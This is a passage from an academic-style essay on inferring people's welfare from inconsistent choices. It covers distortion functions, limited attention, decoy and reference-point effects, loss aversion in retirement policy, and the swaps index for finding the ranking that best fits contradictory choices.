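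If the two groups of customers were alike, Goldin and Reck's method implies that 36.6 percent were consistent choosers, and that 99.5 percent of those preferred to cancel. The method also puts the share of all customers who preferred to cancel between 36.4 and 99.8 percent. Presumably almost everyone was better off without the subscription, so the true share is at the top of that interval, or slightly above it if the 0.2 percent who asked to continue were mistaken. Assuming that swayed customers wanted the same as consistent ones would have given almost the right answer here. An analyst who took the midpoint would have concluded that about a third of customers wanted to keep paying.

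## What does a known mechanism of distortion reveal?

In the Suntasia case the right choice was obvious. When it isn't, an analyst can still work backwards from a person's choices to her possible true rankings, provided he knows how frames distort her choices. Benkert and Netzer describe this distortion with a function, d(ranking, frame), which turns a true ranking and a frame into the ranking she acts on. The analyst lists every possible ranking, works out how somebody with that ranking would choose under each frame he has observed, and keeps the rankings that match her actual choices. These rankings form the identified set. If no ranking matches, he has the wrong distortion function.

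The observer often knows less than this. He may not have recorded the frames, or he may know only what kinds of error people make. Rubinstein and Salant therefore also use a looser distortion function, D(ranking), which gives all the rankings that a person with that true ranking might display.

### Working backwards from two answers

Their voter answered Centre, Right, Left on one occasion and Left, Centre, Right on another. If we again assume that his errors swap only neighbours in his true ranking, each true ranking of the three parties can produce three answers.

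| True ranking | Answers he might give | Fits both actual answers? |
|---|---|---|
| C, R, L | CRL, RCL, CLR | no |
| C, L, R | CLR, LCR, CRL | yes |
| R, C, L | RCL, CRL, RLC | no |
| R, L, C | RLC, LRC, RCL | no |
| L, C, R | LCR, CLR, LRC | no |
| L, R, C | LRC, RLC, LCR | no |

Only Centre, Left, Right remains. With more options the list soon becomes very long, but Rubinstein and Salant prove that a shortcut works. If an answer puts another party between x and y, a small error can't have produced the order of x and y, so that order is the true one. In the answer Centre, Right, Left, Right is between the other two, so he really prefers Centre to Left. In the answer Left, Centre, Right, Centre is between the other two, so he really prefers Left to Right. P* contains neither comparison, because his two answers conflict on both.

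If he had answered Centre, Right, Left both times, his true ranking could have been any of the first three in the table. Under this model, inconsistent answers can rule out more possible true rankings than consistent ones.

When the analyst has also recorded the frames, he can use a more specific mechanism. Rubinstein and Salant suppose that a website highlights some products in a special colour, which can raise a product in the shopper's ranking but never lower it. If she ranks a product that isn't highlighted above another, she must really prefer it. Suppose a shopper displays the ranking abc when a is highlighted and cab when c is highlighted. The first ranking places b above c when neither is highlighted, and the second places a above b when neither is highlighted, so her true ranking is abc. The small-errors model gave acb for the same two rankings, which are the voter's two answers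 with the parties relabelled. If the website had instead highlighted b when she displayed abc and a when she displayed cab, the analyst would have inferred both a over c and c over a, and would have had to reject the model that assumes highlighting never lowers a product.

Some mechanisms reveal how much better one option is than another, as well as which is better. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a shopper maximises the true value of a product multiplied by the number of advertisements she has seen for it. Suppose she chooses a over b after seeing one advertisement for a and two for b, but chooses b after seeing one for a and three for b. Her first choice implies that a is worth more than twice as much as b, and her second that it is worth less than three times as much. The reversal removes the comparison between a and b from P*, but because the mechanism is known, it also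 confines the ratio of their rewards to a narrow interval.

A model can overturn even the comparisons on which every frame agrees. Rubinstein and Salant imagine somebody who ranks four options cbad on one occasion and dbac on another. The only comparison in P* is b over a. Now suppose that whenever she makes a large mistake and reverses two options that are far apart in her true ranking, she also reverses everything between them. Her true ranking can't be cbad, because to display dbac she would have had to move c below a, and she would then have reversed b and a as well. Only cabd and dabc fit both displays, and both put a above b. Nobody has shown that people make mistakes of this kind, and Rubinstein and Salant use the case only to show how far the two approaches can diverge.

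### Noticing only part of the menu

A better documented mechanism is that people overlook options. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) studies a person who has a stable ranking but applies it only to the options she notices. The analyst sees the menu and the choice, but not which options the person noticed.

Without some restriction on attention, he could learn nothing, because she might notice only the option she takes. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that her attention works as a filter. Write Γ(S) for the options she notices in menu S. Then Γ is an attention filter if

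x ∉ Γ(S) implies Γ(S without x) = Γ(S).

The assumption is that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change which options she notices. This is reasonable for someone who looks only at the three cheapest flights, or only at the first page of search results. It fails if options she doesn't consciously notice still clutter the page and distract her from others.

Suppose someone takes x from a menu, but takes something else once z is removed. If she hadn't noticed z, removing it would have left the set of options she noticed unchanged, and she would have taken x again. So she noticed z and still took x, which means she prefers x to z. Taking x when z is available isn't enough to show this preference, since she may not have noticed z.

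The analyst can chain these inferences together, because her true ranking is transitive. As Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, points out, Masatlioglu and colleagues show that P* can then give the wrong answer. The following choices illustrate how:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| a, b, d | a |
| a, d | d |
| b, c, d | b |
| b, d | d |
| a, c | c |
| a, c, d | c |
| a, b, c | b |
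| a, b, c, d | b |

Removing b from the first menu changes her choice from a to d, so she prefers a to b. Removing c from the third menu changes her choice from b to d, so she prefers b to c. She therefore prefers a to c. But she never takes a when c is available, so c P* a. In the model, the two rankings conflict because she overlooks a whenever c is on the menu. The analyst thus learns about her attention as well as her preferences.

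Bernheim and Rangel could reply that a person who overlooks an option has misunderstood the menu, so the analyst should exclude those choices before computing P*. But to do that, he needs to know when she overlooked option a, which he can infer from the recorded choices only by using a model.

The model still leaves much unidentified. In the earlier example with four menus (a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c} and a from all three), it reveals only that she prefers a to b, so the rankings abc, acb and cab all remain possible. Like the shortlisting models, it reveals no preferences if her choices fit one ranking perfectly, because removing an option she didn't choose then never changes her choice.

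### Must a welfare claim rest on a model?

The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti think that welfare claims need a model of how choices arise. As Bernheim describes their position, an economist should state a model that choices could refute and rely on its implications for welfare as long as the data don't reject it. The attention example supports their view, because someone who ignores how the choices arose ranks a and c in the wrong order.

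Bernheim replies that several models can pass every test. If those models lead to different conclusions about welfare, passing the tests is no reason to trust any one of them.

Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who chooses a hotel in two steps. She drops any hotel if another on the list has more stars and a lower price, and then takes the one she likes best among the rest. If b has more stars and a lower price than c, and she likes c better than a and a better than b, she makes exactly the choices observed from the four menus. P* correctly puts a over b, but it also puts b over c, which reverses her preference. The attention model implies only that a is better than b.

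Even if we knew that she chose in these two steps, we would still have to decide which step expresses her welfare. Perhaps she really cares about stars and price, and her liking in the second step is a whim. Or perhaps the first step is a crude shortcut that discards the hotel she would enjoy most. In another two-step model, by Manzini and Mariotti, a person discards whole categories of options and then chooses by "preference" among the rest. Bernheim objects that one could just as well call the first step "preference", which would change the welfare conclusions but not the predicted choices.

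Bernheim makes the same point about present bias. In the earlier example, a person prefers on Thursday to get 110 units of benefit on Saturday rather than 100 on Friday, but takes the 100 when Friday comes. The model with β = 0.8 predicts both choices, and it can be read in several ways that all predict the same behaviour. On one reading, she really values all days equally and on Friday mistakenly gives extra weight to the present, so the 110 units are better for her. On another, her true values fall by a fifth with each day of delay, and anxiety about the future makes her exaggerate later benefits. Seen from Thursday, Friday's 100 units are then worth 80 to her and Saturday's 110 are worth 70.4, so the 100 units are better and Thursday's choice is the mistake. Bernheim lists further readings, including one in which a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer bargain inside her and β is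 the planner's share of the power.

He doubts that brain scans would settle the matter, because a scan can show that two systems are involved without showing which one is making the mistake. Suppose immediate and delayed rewards activate different regions, as one well-known study found. Activity in the region for immediate rewards might be temptation, and activity in the other might be excessive worry about the future.

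Rubinstein and Salant's partial answer is to keep every model that the data haven't refuted and report all the rankings that at least one of these models allows. In the example above, an analyst who can't decide between small errors and highlighting reports both acb and abc, but still knows that a is the best option. This treats uncertainty about the model like any other source of partial identification.

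The difficulty is deciding which models to put on the list. If the list includes a model of a person who always picks what is worst for her, the set includes every ranking turned upside down. Nobody would add that model, but as Bernheim says, the reason for leaving it out can't come from her choices. Benkert and Netzer accept this and expect distortion functions to come from other evidence, such as eye-tracking or records of what people look at online. They argue that even ordinary welfare economics depends on an outside assumption of this kind. Eye-tracking could well show whether the person in the attention example saw a, but not whether the traveller's liking or her first step should count, and Bernheim's objection seems to me strongest there.

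### Inertia or advice?

Default effects allow a fair test of both positions. Suppose an employee stays out of the pension plan under opt-in and joins under opt-out. She may be following the default out of inertia. Say that joining is worth 3 units more to her than staying out, and that filling in the form to leave the default takes 5 units of effort. She then keeps whichever default she is given, and so does a colleague for whom joining is worth 3 units less than staying out. If inertia explains her choices, she could prefer either option, and we can infer only that their values to her differ by no more than 5 units.

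Or she may take the default as advice. Suppose the plan is worth 10 units to her if it suits people in her position and −10 if it doesn't, and she can't tell which. If the firm enrols her automatically, she puts the chance that it suits her at 80 percent. Joining is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 units on average, and she stays in. Under opt-in she puts the chance at 20 percent, joining is worth −6, and she stays out. She makes the same choices as under inertia, but joining and staying out now differ in value by 10 units. Her choices are also consistent, because she wants to join if the plan suits her and the default changed only her belief about whether it does.

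Enrolment rates under the two defaults can't distinguish these explanations, as Bernheim would expect, but other observations can. If the firm made the form effortless, people held back by inertia would start choosing what they prefer, while people who took the default as advice would keep following it. If the firm announced that it had picked the default by tossing a coin, people would no longer have reason to treat it as advice, but inertia would still keep some from switching. So Manzini and Mariotti's programme can make progress here, provided that the analyst tests the models on more than the choices they were built to explain.

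But the two experiments would not settle whether the 5 units of effort are real. If they are, the employee who would gain 3 units from joining is right to stay out under opt-in. Benkert and Netzer note that a default with substantial switching costs is no longer a pure frame. Alternatively, the form might take ten minutes, and she might exaggerate the effort because she is procrastinating. She would then lose almost 3 units by staying out. She behaves the same way in both cases, and in both she would join if the form took no effort.

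### What badges and prices can identify

Two recent papers show exactly what an analyst can recover by varying one feature of the situation. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, study badges such as "editor's pick". The menu stays fixed, and the frame is the set of products that carry a badge. Product x is worth u(x) to the shopper if it has no badge and u(x) + v(x) if it has one, where v(x) is never negative.

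For a single shopper, the model holds exactly when removing the badge from a product she didn't take never changes her choice. Checking this for frames with up to three badges is enough. The analyst then learns which product she likes best when there are no badges, which other products would beat it if they had one, and how those products rank against each other when they all have badges. He doesn't learn how she ranks the remaining products without badges, since she never takes them. He also can't tell from her choices whether u or u + v measures her welfare, which depends on whether the badge misleads her or gives her useful information.

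Usually a shop knows only the share of customers who buy each product. Cheung and Masatlioglu assume that customers differ but each fits the model, and they work out which shares are possible. In their example, 70 percent buy product a when nothing has a badge, 45 percent when only b or only c has one, and 10 percent when both do. These shares are impossible under the model, because anyone who leaves a when both b and c have badges would also leave if only the one they find more attractive had its badge. Each badge alone draws away 25 percent, so both together can draw away at most 50 percent, and at least 20 percent should still buy a.

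Even if the shares pass every such test, they may not reveal how many customers of each type there are. Cheung and Masatlioglu give a case with two products:

| Products with a badge | Share who buy a |
|---|---|
| both | 40% |
| only a | 70% |
| only b | 10% |
| neither | 60% |

Here exactly 10 percent of customers always buy a and exactly 30 percent always buy b. The other 60 percent respond to badges, and the data only partly identify their types. For instance, between 20 and 30 percent buy a unless b alone has a badge.

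A stronger assumption yields exact numbers. Suppose each product's share of sales equals its value divided by the total value of all the products, with v(x) added to the value of each product that has a badge. The analyst then needs only the shares when nothing has a badge and when each product has one in turn. Suppose a, b and c have 50, 30 and 20 percent of sales without badges, and a badge on c changes this to 40, 24 and 36 percent. If the values without badges are set at 50, 30 and 20, c's value must rise to 45 to give it 36 percent of sales, so its badge is worth 25. The assumption requires c to take customers from a and b in proportion to their original sales, which the analyst can check. It does so here, because a and b still sell in the ratio of five to three.

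Patel varies the price instead. His consumers choose whether to buy a product. They all have the same preferences, but each considers the product only if its price is below a personal threshold. He asks how much a price rise hurts them, measured by the loss of income that would hurt them equally at the old price.

The analysis depends on the lowest price at which nobody buys. If some people consider the product at any price, they stop buying only when it is no longer worth the money, so this price shows what the product is worth to everybody. The analyst can then calculate the exact distribution of losses. If everyone has a price above which they stop considering the product, the last buyers may stop while it is still worth buying. The lowest price at which nobody buys is then only a lower bound on the product's worth, and the loss to those who stop buying is at least that price minus the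 original one.

Patel proves that this model fits any data that fit a common form of the standard model, in which everybody pays attention, tastes differ, and income doesn't affect the choice. In his example, the share of consumers who buy falls steadily from 100 percent when the product is free to zero at $3. When the price rises from $1 to $2, a third of consumers keep buying and lose $1 each, and a third weren't buying anyway and lose nothing. The loss to the third who stop depends on the model. In the standard model, the product was worth between $1 and $2 to them, so they lose less than $1 each. In the attention model, it was worth at least $3 to everyone, so they lose at least $2 each. The average loss across all consumers is 50 cents in the standard model and at least $1 in the attention model.

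The larger figure depends on assuming that everyone has the same preferences, which lets Patel infer what the product is worth to one person from what others pay for it. He finds this philosophically unappealing and suggests checking the results against experiments that observe the same consumer in different settings. Consumers probably differ in both taste and attention, and he concludes that one often can't tell from choices alone which of the two made someone stop buying.

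## What do reference points and decoy options reveal?

A person's choice between two options can reverse because of a third option that she doesn't take, or because of what she already owns or expects to get. Unlike badges and prices, these influences aren't attached to the options. She then judges the options by comparing them with something else, which economists call a reference point. The analyst often can't observe the reference point, so he has to infer both it and the reward function from the same choices.

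### Adding a worse laptop

A shop gives its laptops ratings out of ten:

| Laptop | Speed | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 4 |
| y | 4 | 8 |
| z | 6 | 2 |

A shopper offered only laptops x and y takes y. When the shop adds laptop z, she takes x. Laptop z is worse than x in both respects but faster than y. Researchers call this reversal the attraction effect and an option like z a decoy.

*A Theory of Reference Point Formation* (Kıbrıs, Masatlioglu and Suleymanov, 2018) shows that loss aversion, giving losses more weight than equal gains, can produce the effect if the most eye-catching option serves as the reference point. Suppose each rating point above the reference point counts as 1 and each point below it as −2, and that z catches the shopper's eye most and x least. Without z, she judges x against y. Laptop x gains 4 for speed but loses 8 for battery life, so she takes y. With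 z available, she judges both laptops against z. Laptop x scores 2 + 2 = 4 and y scores 6 − 4 = 2, so she takes x.

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) derives the same reversal without a reference point, using only the order of the options on each attribute. Adding z puts x two places ahead of y for speed, while x stays one place behind y for battery life. In a simple version, the shopper scores each laptop by how many others it beats on each attribute, with a weight of 0.4 on speed and 0.6 on battery life. Without z, y scores 0.6 and x scores 0.4, but adding z raises x to 1.4 and y to only 1.2.

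Simonson and Tversky tested the decoy effect with pens. As *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) recounts, 36 percent of one group took a nice pen and 64 percent took $6 instead. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2 percent did, but 46 percent took the nice pen. If the groups were alike, at least 10 percent of people would have switched from the money to the nice pen when the less attractive pen was added.

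The bounds used for the pension default also apply here if the extra pen makes nobody give up the nice one. Then 36 percent take the nice pen with or without the extra pen, and 52 percent take the money either way, so between 36 and 48 percent of people prefer the nice pen to $6.

The decoy effect doesn't always replicate. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) reports no decoy effect in an experiment with lotteries, and a pilot with different lotteries had similar results. Only one participant (about 1.5 percent) chose the decoy in each of two treatments, so people did avoid it. But each lottery had three outcomes, which may have made it hard to notice that the decoy was worse than one of the alternatives. The other alternative had a larger top prize than either of these, which may have cancelled the decoy's influence.

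Marketing researchers disagree about how much the decoy effect matters outside the laboratory. Some argue that it depends on comparisons that are easy when products are described by stylised numbers and much harder when people see the products. Others have found it even in tests of visual perception. The evidence supports treating decoys as a cause of reversals in some settings, but not assuming that every worse option acts as a decoy.

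### Inferring a reference point from choices

Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2015), in *Revealed (P)Reference Theory*, developed a model in which the analyst observes only menus and choices and doesn't need to know which option is the reference point, or even which attributes the person cares about.

In the model, the person has a reward function u and a list of respects in which she compares options. On some menus she has no reference point and takes the option with the highest u. On others, her reference point is one of the options she doesn't take. She rules out every option that is worse than it in any respect, and takes the one with the highest u among the rest. The shopper fits this model if u ranks y above x and x above z. When z is her reference point, she rules out y because it is slower than z, and takes x.

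Dean (2022), in *Where Do Reference Points Come From?*, explains how choices reveal a reference point. Option z is a revealed reference for x if x becomes acceptable against some y only when z is also available. It is also one if y was acceptable in the pair but, with z added, the person is willing to take x and no longer y. Dean gives four conditions on her choices:

- Choices from pairs never run in a circle. If she is willing to take x over y and y over z, she is willing to take x over z.
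- If she is willing to take either x or y from a large menu, she is willing to take either from {x, y}.
- If z helps x in this way and x helps w, then z must not harm w. The same goes for longer chains.
- Cover a menu with smaller menus, at least one of them a pair, so that each contains something she took from the full menu. In at least one of them, she must take exactly those of its options that she took from the full menu.

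The last condition holds because one of the smaller menus contains the reference point, where it must have the same effect as in the full menu. If the full menu has no reference point, the smaller menus have none either. The condition makes the model testable. If the shopper took x from all three laptops, y from {x, y} and z from {x, z}, no reference point could explain her choices.

In this model, choices from pairs always follow u, so an analyst who sees her choice from every pair can recover the whole ranking, though not how much better one option is than another. Suppose u ranked x above y and she still took y from {x, y}. The reference point is an option she doesn't take, so it would have to be x. But x is not worse than itself in any respect, so she couldn't have ruled it out and would have taken it.

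He learns less about the reference points. The shopper's reference point must be z, because she took x, and she would have taken y if y had been the reference point. He can infer that y is worse than z in at least one respect that matters to her and that x is worse in none, but he can't tell which respect it is. If someone's choices all fit one ranking, he can't tell whether that person has no reference points or has some that never rule out the best option.

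### Four readings of one reversal

Suppose the analyst also sees the shopper take x from {x, z} and y from {y, z}. These are all the menus that three laptops allow, and the loss-averse shopper would make the same choices. Four methods give four different identified sets:

| Method | What it implies | Rankings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| P* | x and y are better than z | xyz, yxz |
| Limited attention | x is better than z | xyz, xzy, yxz |
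| Ok and colleagues | y is better than x, and x than z | yxz |
| Kıbrıs and colleagues | x is better than y, and y than z | xyz |

P* doesn't rank x and y, because she chooses each of them when the other is available. The attention model ranks x above z, because removing z changes her choice. It doesn't rank x and y either, since she may have overlooked x in the pair or y in the full menu.

The last two methods each give a single ranking, but they rank x and y differently. In this version of their model, Kıbrıs and colleagues assume that the person has one reward function and that the most eye-catching option can rule out others. Removing z changes her choice, so z must be the most eye-catching of the three. She takes x from {x, z} and y from {y, z}, so z rules out neither, and both are better than z. She can therefore take either x or y when all three are available, and she takes x, so x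 is better than y. She takes y from {x, y} only because y is the more eye-catching of the two and rules out x.

The two models lead to different readings because Ok and colleagues assume that the shopper never takes the reference point, which means that a choice from a pair can't be distorted. Kıbrıs and colleagues allow her to take it, so even a choice from a pair can be distorted. Circular choices from pairs would therefore count against the first model but not necessarily against the second. The shopper's choices from pairs aren't circular, so her choices fit both models. Evidence about what catches her eye could refute the second reading, for example if she noticed x before y, but finding the order that this reading predicts would not refute the first.

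If loss aversion produced the reversal, she would instead be indifferent between x and y without the extra weight on losses, because each option's ratings add up to 12.

A choice from the larger menu can be more informative than a choice from the pair, even though the pair has no third option to distract the chooser. Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, recalls an example from Luce and Raiffa. A diner takes chicken when the only other dish is steak tartare, but he takes the steak tartare when the restaurant also offers frog legs, because he infers from the frog legs that the kitchen is good. His choices have the same form as the shopper's, with chicken as y, steak as x and frog legs as z. If the kitchen really is good, he is better off with the steak, and he chose chicken from the pair only because he didn't know the kitchen was good.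 An analyst who follows Ok and colleagues' model would rank the chicken higher.

The analyst has to know why adding z changes the choice. If a shop adds a bad laptop, z, only to sell a similar one, x, the shopper learns nothing about x from z, and the choice made without z seems more trustworthy. The choice made with z seems more trustworthy when the shopper does learn something about x from z.

### Reference points that are not on the menu

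Sometimes the reference point is what a person already has. *Reference Point Effects* describes an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave mugs to a random half of the participants and let them trade. About 11 mugs should have changed hands in each round, because half of the people who valued mugs most would have started without one. Participants traded 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs in the four rounds. The median owner valued a mug at $5.25 and the median non-owner at $2.75.

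Suppose a person would ask $5.25 for a mug as an owner and offer $2.75 as a non-owner. If both frames count, P* leaves the mug's value anywhere between those prices. A model of loss aversion can narrow it to one number, but that number depends on which losses the model gives extra weight, and two versions fit both prices exactly. If only the loss of the mug gets extra weight, the mug is worth $2.75 to her and she multiplies that loss by about 1.9. If paying money also feels like a loss, an owner asks the mug's value times the weight, and a non-owner offers the value divided by the weight. The mug is then worth about $3.80, and the weight is about 1.4.

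People with status quo bias keep what they have more often than their preferences justify. As Kıbrıs and colleagues explain, Masatlioglu and Ok model this bias with a single reward function and a status quo that can rule out some alternatives but never itself. If a person gives up the status quo for x, then x is better, because she could have stayed. If she stays, the analyst learns nothing about x, because she may have ruled it out without considering how good it was. Goldin and Reck's assumptions about defaults similarly make a choice most informative when it goes against the frame.

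The reference point may also be what a person expects, as Kőszegi and Rabin proposed. Dean gives the example of a shopper who values a pair of earmuffs at 1 and weights losses by λ. If she expected to buy them, going without feels like a loss, and she pays any price below λ. If she didn't expect to buy them, the payment feels like a loss, and she pays only below 1/λ. With λ = 2, whether she buys at any price between 0.50 and 2 depends on what she expected. An analyst who sees her buy at 1.50 but doesn't know what she expected can't infer that the earmuffs are worth 1.50 to her.

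Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether expectations have this effect. Dean reports that Ericson and Fuster found people less willing to trade a mug when they were more likely to have to keep it, while Heffetz and List found the opposite. Averages may hide differences between people. Goette and colleagues first measured people's attitudes to losses and then varied the chance that they would have to trade. As that chance rose from zero to one half, trading rose from 33 to 49 percent among loss-averse people but fell from 43 to 18 percent among those who give gains more weight than losses.

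People differ outside the laboratory too. Some economists think that taxi drivers aim for a daily income and treat anything less as a loss, which could explain why they stop early on good days. Blow and Crawford (2026) reanalysed records of drivers' working hours without assuming particular formulas for their preferences. Neither the standard model nor the reference-dependent model was clearly better overall, but the reference-dependent model predicted the behaviour of a significant fraction of drivers better. An analyst who corrected every driver's choices for loss aversion would therefore probably misjudge many drivers.

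### Do feelings of loss count as welfare?

An analyst who knows the reference point and how heavily a person weights losses must still decide whether the feeling of loss is part of her welfare. An owner who asks $5.25 for her mug may be right that losing it would hurt that much. If so, owning the mug changes how good it is for her to keep it, and ownership is not a pure frame. But she may be overestimating a loss that she would soon forget.

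Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, work out what follows from each judgement without trying to settle which is right. Their main case is retirement. Many pension systems set a normal retirement age, and working beyond it can feel like losing leisure.

Suppose that, leaving aside feelings of loss, a worker's well-being is highest if she retires at 67 and falls by the square of the number of years by which she misses that age. The normal retirement age is 65, and each year she works beyond it feels like a loss of 5 units. She retires at 65, which leaves her 4 units below the maximum. If the government raises the normal age to 66, she retires at 66 and is only 1 unit below it. She is 3 units better off whether or not we count feelings of loss, because she never works past the normal age and so never feels any.

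A colleague is just like her except that he feels a loss of only 2 units a year. He retires at 66 under both rules, but his last year at work feels like a loss only under the old rule. Raising the normal age makes him 2 units better off if that feeling counts and makes no difference if it is a bias.

Reck and Seibold separate two effects of changing a reference point. The direct effect is the change in how a given outcome feels, and the behavioural effect is the change in what people do. If feelings of loss count toward welfare, only the direct effect of a small change matters, because people were already choosing what was best for them. If those feelings are a bias, only the behavioural effect matters. In simple models of loss aversion, both effects have the same sign, so the analyst can tell whether moving the reference point helps without deciding whether feelings of loss count.

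Financial incentives are different, because their effect on welfare depends on whether the feeling of loss is a bias. If the normal age is still 65 and the government pays the first worker 3 units for each year she works beyond it, she retires at 66. The later date is worth 3 units to her apart from the subsidy, which is a transfer from taxpayers. Society gains 3 units if her feeling of loss is a bias, but is 2 units worse off if the feeling counts, because she also suffers a loss of 5.

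Reck and Seibold applied their analysis to administrative records of German retirees. Among workers born in 1946, retirements bunched sharply at the normal retirement age, with an estimated excess of 31.29 (standard error 6.42). Such estimates are usually multiples of the number of people who would otherwise have retired at that point. Seibold had earlier shown that financial incentives couldn't explain the bunching.

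In simulations with simple loss aversion, raising the normal retirement age by one year improved welfare whether the feeling of loss was treated as a bias or counted as part of welfare. A larger pension credit for each year of delayed retirement had ambiguous effects. If the feeling is a bias, the best credit is large because it counteracts retiring too early. If the feeling counts, a moderate credit can still help because people who work longer improve the pension system's finances, but a very large one lowers welfare. The simulations in Reck and Seibold's *Supplemental Appendix* extend to a normal retirement age of 67 and a credit of 36 percent a year.

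Taken literally, the simple model implies that governments should set the normal age as high as possible. Reck and Seibold resist this conclusion, partly because people may also have a reference point for consumption. Working less can then feel like a loss of income, just as working more feels like a loss of leisure. If the sense of lost income is strong enough, raising the normal age eventually does harm. Workers also might not take an extremely high normal age seriously. In the published article, Reck and Seibold (2026) limit their favourable finding to local increases in the normal age. Many reforms also cut benefits when they raise the normal age, and these reforms can leave the average worker worse off even when society as a whole gains.

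## Which single ranking fits best, and what does choosing it hide?

An analyst who has no model of how frames or reference points distort a person's choices can still look for a ranking that comes closest to matching those choices. One always exists, however contradictory the choices are. But closeness can be measured in several ways, and the result can depend on how often the person happened to see each frame.

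### From budgets to swaps

In 1973 Sydney Afriat proposed measuring a shopper's inconsistency by shrinking all her budgets by the same percentage until her purchases stop contradicting each other. Suppose she spends $100 on basket x when basket y would have cost $95, and later spends $100 on y when x would have cost $90. If both budgets were cut by slightly more than 5 percent, she couldn't have afforded y the first time. Buying x would no longer reveal that she prefers it to y, and the contradiction would disappear. Afriat's efficiency index is the share of the budgets that remains, here about 95 percent. Calculating it requires prices, and it doesn't measure how often the contradictions occur.

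In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed counting the fewest choices an analyst must discard so that the rest fit one ranking. This is the simple measure of closeness from the three-option example. It works without prices, but it treats every contradictory choice as equally bad, so taking the worst of ten options counts the same as taking the second best.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, count the better options that the person passed over. Taking the second best of ten costs one swap, because the chosen option would have to change places with one other to reach the top. Taking the worst costs nine. Their swaps index is

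min over rankings ≻ of Σ f(A, a) × |{x ∈ A : x ≻ a}|,

where f(A, a) is the share of observations in which the person met menu A and took a, and the last factor is the number of options in A that the ranking puts above a. The best-fitting ranking is the one with the smallest sum. Apesteguia and Ballester interpret the sum as the welfare she loses through her inconsistent choices if that ranking is the true one. This is a rough measure of welfare, since passing over a slightly better option costs as much as passing over a far better one.

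In one experiment, 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. For each of 70 participants, a single ranking fitted every choice. Among the others, the swaps and Houtman-Maks indices ordered people almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97), while the correlation between swaps and Afriat's index was only 0.51. Swaps and Houtman-Maks still disagree about some individuals, because swaps counts the better options a person passed over and Houtman-Maks counts the choices that must be discarded to restore consistency. One participant would have to discard only two choices, but those choices passed over five better options. Another would have to discard three, each of which passed over only one better option.

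### What the index assumes

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index is the only measure, apart from a change of scale, with these seven properties:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Continuity | A small change in the data changes the index only slightly |
| Rationality | The index is zero exactly when one ranking fits every choice |
| Concavity | Merging two data sets never gives less than the weighted average of their indices |
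| Piecewise linearity | The possible data sets divide into as many groups as there are rankings, and within a group, merging gives exactly that average |
| Ordinal consistency | The cost of a rare mistake depends only on how the options on that menu are ranked |
| Disjoint composition | If two menus share only the chosen option, a rare mistake on the combined menu costs as much as the same choice from both separately |
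| Neutrality | Relabelling the options changes nothing |

Of the seven properties, the Houtman-Maks index lacks only disjoint composition. An analyst who gives up neutrality can weight each pair of options differently, for instance by their prices. None of the seven properties concerns frames. The data include only the menu and the choice, so two choices of option a from the same menu count equally even if the person made them under different frames.

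The index recovers the true ranking if, for every two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that contain both. Any other ranking has at least one pair of neighbouring options in the wrong order. Swapping them changes only the penalty for choosing one when the other is available, and it lowers the total penalty because she chooses the better one more often. Repeating this step leads to the true ranking, which therefore has the lowest total.

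Several models of random error produce this pattern, including one in which the person usually takes the best option but occasionally picks another at random. The pattern can fail if she often overlooks good options or if most of the data come from a frame that favours the worse option.

Finding the best ranking can be hard. For each pair x and y, placing x above y adds one swap for every time she chose y when x was available. Computer scientists call the search for the ranking with the fewest total swaps the linear ordering problem. Ten options have 3.6 million rankings and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion, and no known method is fast on every large case. Researchers can use exact algorithms, or faster ones that find a good ranking but not always the best.

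### A tie that the sampling decides

Suppose a person chooses ten times from each pair of the options a, b and c. From {a, b} she takes a 6 times and b 4 times. From {b, c} she takes b 7 times and c 3 times, and from {a, c} she takes c 6 times and a 4 times. The ranking abc contradicts the 4 choices of b over a, the 3 of c over b and the 6 of c over a, so its total is 13 swaps. The second column adds two more choices of b over a.

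| Ranking | Swaps | Swaps after two more choices of b |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 13 | 15 |
| bca | 13 | 13 |
| bac | 15 | 15 |
| cab | 15 | 17 |
| acb | 17 | 19 |
| cba | 17 | 17 |

At first abc and bca tie, although they disagree about whether a is the best or worst option. The two further choices make bca the only best fit. But suppose that she always takes a from {a, b} under frame 1 and b under frame 2. Then the original 6 and 4 are just the numbers of times she met each frame, and the two further choices favor bca because she made them under frame 2. If she had made them under frame 1, abc would have been the best fit instead.

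Apesteguia and Ballester prove that exact ties are exceptional if the frequencies can take any value, but near-ties are more common and just as troublesome. An analyst can reveal them by reporting a tolerance set, which contains every ranking whose loss is within a stated distance of the minimum. With the original data, a tolerance of zero leaves abc and bca, a tolerance of two adds bac and cab, and a tolerance of four admits all six rankings. The two best rankings agree only that b is above c, and at a tolerance of two the rankings no longer all agree on any pair.

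One more choice from a pair changes the gap between two rankings by at most one swap. A tolerance of two therefore includes every ranking that two more such choices could have made best. To treat the tolerance set as an identified set, the analyst must assume that the true ranking is within that tolerance of the best one. The data can't justify this assumption. A thousand more choices under frame 2 would put abc a thousand swaps behind bca, which would exclude abc at any modest tolerance without making it less likely to be true.

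The analyst can deal with this by varying the weight on each frame. If we hold the other two menus fixed and let s be the share of the ten choices from {a, b} that the chooser makes under frame 1, abc requires 19 − 10s swaps and bca requires 7 + 10s. The best fit is abc when s is above 0.6 and bca when it is below, and no other ranking is ever best. An analyst who reports both rankings can conclude only that b ranks above c, but that conclusion doesn't depend on how often each frame occurred.

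### Overruling a choice that nothing contradicts

The best fit can also reverse a comparison in P*. Consider these choices:

| Menu | Choice | Times |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | 1 |
| y, z | y | 10 |
| x, z | z | 10 |
| x, y, z | z | 1 |

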